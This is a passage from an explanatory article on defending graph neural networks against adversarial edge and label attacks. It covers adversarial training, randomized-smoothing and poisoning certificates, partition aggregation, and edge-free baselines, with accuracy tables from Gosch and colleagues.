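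Making image classifiers robust usually lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, whereas the graph models in the re-test that were more accurate on the unaltered graph also tended to be more robust. Mujkanovic and colleagues caution that stronger graph defences might still reveal a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main exception to the failures of image defences. Athalye and colleagues found that it didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and one version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8/255 of its range. The leading models on RobustBench have since reached about 75%.

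For a graph, the method looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over G̃ in B(G) of Σ ℓ(f_θ(G̃)ᵢ, yᵢ)

G is the original graph, B(G) is the set of altered graphs that the budget allows, and the sum adds up the loss ℓ over the labelled nodes. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker could cause in the current network, and training adjusts the weights to minimise it. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so in practice the developer alternates between attacking the current network and improving its weights on the attacked graph. The formula for images is the same except that the attacker changes pixels.

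Early studies of adversarial training on graphs reported modest gains, but they combined it with self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions as if they were true. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) separated the two on Cora and found that self-training accounted for most of the gain. Adversarial training alone could even make the GCN less robust.

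The reason is how researchers usually test node classification. The test nodes are in the graph during training, so the model has already seen their correct links when an evasion attack changes them. A defender could store the original graph and use it in place of any graph that arrives later, and no evasion attack would change the model's accuracy. Gosch and colleagues prove that this trivial defence is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem if the underlying model has the lowest possible error on the original graph.

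The first model's predictions come from the unaltered graph, so they give the second model information about it. The researchers also showed that a network can learn something close to this trick. A flexible GNN trained against a very strong attacker memorised which label went with which node's words. It learned to behave like a network that doesn't use edges, and its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks. Such a model would be of little use for new nodes, whose labels it had not memorised.

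The remedy is to keep test data out of training, as image researchers do. Gosch and colleagues trained their models without the test nodes and added them afterwards. They also made two other changes.

One was to use a model that, unlike a GCN, can learn how to pass information along the edges. This model, GPRGNN, computes

softmax(γ₀H + γ₁ÂH + γ₂Â²H + … + γ_K Â^K H)

where H comes from a network that reads each node's features separately. Training sets the coefficients γ, which determine how much the model uses information from each number of steps away. If γ₀ is 1 and the others are 0, it ignores the edges altogether.

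The other change was to limit the attacker at each node as well as across the graph. A budget of 5% of the edges in Cora-ML allows hundreds of changes, and most nodes have fewer than three edges, so an attacker can replace whole neighbourhoods. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network against an attacker without per-node limits, the trained model made almost no use of the edges. With per-node limits, it became robust and still used the edges. For most graphs, they allowed changes to at most half of a node's edges, rounded down.

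The table shows each model's accuracy on Citeseer after evasion attacks designed for that model. The attack budget is 25% of the number of links the attacked nodes have. Adversarial training used an attacker with per-node limits.

| Model | Training | No attack | Attack with limits per node | Attack without limits per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN | Adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
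| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| Soft-median model | Ordinary | 72.9% | 61.5% | 52.6% |

Adversarial training raised the GCN's accuracy under the limited attack by 11 percentage points and GPRGNN's by 19, so the method works much better with a model that can change how it uses the edges. It barely lowered accuracy on the unaltered graph. On Cora-ML, the limited attack reduced the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy from 83.3% to 74.4% and the ordinary GCN's from 82.5% to 48.5%. Adversarial training also helped on Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, where the defended model had 33.8% accuracy under attack and the GCN 15.8%, although the defended model's accuracy before the attack was about four points lower.

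These results support the prediction that a remedy for CNNs should also help GNNs. The limit per node makes the attacker fairly weak, since it protects the only link of any node that has just one, but the defence also helped when Gosch and colleagues removed the limit. They tested only evasion attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues had left adversarial training out of their study partly because it starts from a clean graph. If the attacker has poisoned the graph beforehand, the method might train the network to keep making the wrong predictions.

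### Randomized smoothing for edge changes

Certificates can also cover changed edges, and randomized smoothing can provide them for any model. It classifies many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the most common answer. It usually alters images by adding noise to the pixels, and it alters graphs by deleting and adding edges.

Gosch and colleagues classified 100,000 randomly altered copies of a graph. In each copy, they deleted each existing edge with a probability of 60% and added each missing edge with a probability of 1%. An edge in the original graph therefore remains in 40% of the copies, so an attacker who adds an edge to that graph raises that edge's frequency from 1% to 40% but does not otherwise affect the copies.

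Suppose a class wins 90% of the votes on the original graph. At worst, all those votes come from copies without the new edge, which make up 99% of the total, so about 91% of the copies without the edge vote for the class. After the attack, 60% of the copies still lack the edge. Even if every other copy votes for something else, the class keeps 0.60 × 91%, or about 55% of the votes, and the prediction stands. The same calculation shows that any share above about 83% is safe against one added edge. Three added edges require about 99%, and five deleted edges about 96%. (The real certificate also allows for sampling error, and holds with a confidence of 95%.)

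Certified accuracy is the share of nodes whose prediction is both correct and proved unchangeable within the budget. The results on Citeseer were:

| Model | Training | No change | Three added edges | Five deleted edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Soft-median model | Ordinary | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN | Adversarial | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

The GCN did badly even without an attack because the random changes leave far more random links than real ones. In each copy, a graph the size of Citeseer, with about 2,100 nodes and 3,700 edges, keeps about 1,500 of its edges and gains some 22,000 random ones, and a GCN averages over all of them. The adversarially trained GPRGNN still classified most nodes correctly, which suggests that it relied mainly on the papers' own words under these conditions. If a paper has three links, a certificate against five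 deletions proves that the model would classify it the same way without any of them.

A certificate from randomised smoothing is much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, but the model has to classify inputs with random noise added. This is also a drawback for images, where noise hides detail. On graphs, the noise also adds connections, and the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of nodes.

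### Certificates against poisoning

Smoothing a trained model gives no guarantee against poisoning. Certificates that do are recent.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents the first robustness certificate for GNNs whose node features an attacker has poisoned. It also covers backdoors, poisoning attacks that make a model err when a chosen trigger appears in its input. The method uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train, to turn predicting the effect of training on altered data into an optimisation problem that a solver can handle. Sabanayagam and colleagues followed in 2025 with a certificate for poisoned labels. Both certificates apply to networks of unlimited width, and the one for labels cannot handle more than about 100 to 200 training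 labels.

Image researchers have a more scalable method, deep partition aggregation. It divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. A poisoned training image can affect only the classifier whose part contains it. If 60 of 80 classifiers vote for one class and 15 for the runner-up, the lead is 45. Each changed vote narrows it by at most two, so 22 poisoned images cannot overturn the result. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 parts of 50 images each, the method has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 changed labels.

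Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, tried the same method on graphs and found that it fails because there is too little data to divide. With 80 parts, each classifier on Cora-ML had about ten labelled papers for seven classes, and accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for a GCN trained on everything. Dividing the edges into more than about 30 parts made the combined classifiers do worse than a network that ignores edges.

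ST-GPA fills in missing labels and edges with predictions. To defend against poisoned labels, it applies label propagation to each classifier's few known labels and adds the most confident results to that classifier's training data. It then trains a first network and adds that network's confident predictions too. To defend against poisoned edges, it uses a first network to predict the nodes' classes, then adds links between nodes that probably share a class. It makes these predictions separately for each part of the data, so a poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote.

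These additions restored the accuracy of the vote to between 70% and 80% in most cases, and greatly increased the number of changes that the certificates cover. Against poisoned labels, the results can be compared with the exact certificate from 2025 on a small two-class version of Cora-ML:

| Certificate | Certified accuracy, 5% of labels changed | Certified accuracy, 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
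| ST-GPA | 66.5% | 36.2% |
| Exact certificate for very wide networks | 68.7% | 32.6% |

The difference at 5% means little because ST-GPA's result there has a standard deviation of 17.8 percentage points. Its practical advantage is that it scales to large graphs. The label certificate also works on a citation network of 169,000 papers, although finding extra links takes too much computation on a graph of that size.

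ST-GPA depends on homophily, because both kinds of guess assume that linked nodes share a class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when the share exceeded 70%. The share in Cora is 81%. It is also unclear how close the guarantees come to the true limit. An attack computed on a single GCN did little damage to the vote, but nobody has yet developed a strong attack for such a system.

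The image method therefore carried over to graphs in principle, since its proof needs only that each poisoned item affects one part of the data. But a fiftieth of a citation network's edges leaves most papers without any links, whereas the same fraction of a photograph collection can still be a useful training set.

### A network that ignores edges

Graphs also allow a defence that images do not, which is to ignore the part of the input under attack. A fully connected network never uses the edges, so no structure attack, before or after training, can change its predictions. An image classifier cannot ignore the pixels an attacker might change, because they are its only input.

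A model that doesn't use the edges loses the accuracy they would have added. Gosch, Chen and colleagues measured this loss with labels for 30% of the nodes in each graph, and the diffusion model APPNP was the most accurate in their comparison.

| Graph | Edge-free network | GCN | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 83.4% |
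| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% |

Ignoring the edges lowered accuracy relative to APPNP by about 2 percentage points on Citeseer and by 11 to 16 on the other datasets. The edge-free network beat the GCN on Citeseer. The loss is greater when labels are scarce, as on Cora, where the gap was much larger with 20 labelled papers per class.

Attacks on a graph's edges can't affect an edge-free network, so its accuracy is the minimum that any defence or certificate against these attacks should beat. If a defended GNN is less accurate than this under attack, discarding the graph would work better. Gosch, Chen and colleagues report that PGNNCert, a 2025 certificate against poisoned edges, gave weaker guarantees than an edge-free network on every graph they tried. ST-GPA gave stronger guarantees for a range of attack budgets, but often by a small margin. When it uses 800 parts on Cora-ML, each classifier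 has only about ten of the original edges, and most of its links are predicted from the papers' words and labels.

A network that uses no edges is still vulnerable to feature attacks, and its predictions stay the same even when new edges should change them. For feature attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation as a baseline, since it uses no features and is therefore unaffected by altered words. A defender can therefore discard either edges or features, whichever the attacker can change, as long as the attacker cannot change both.
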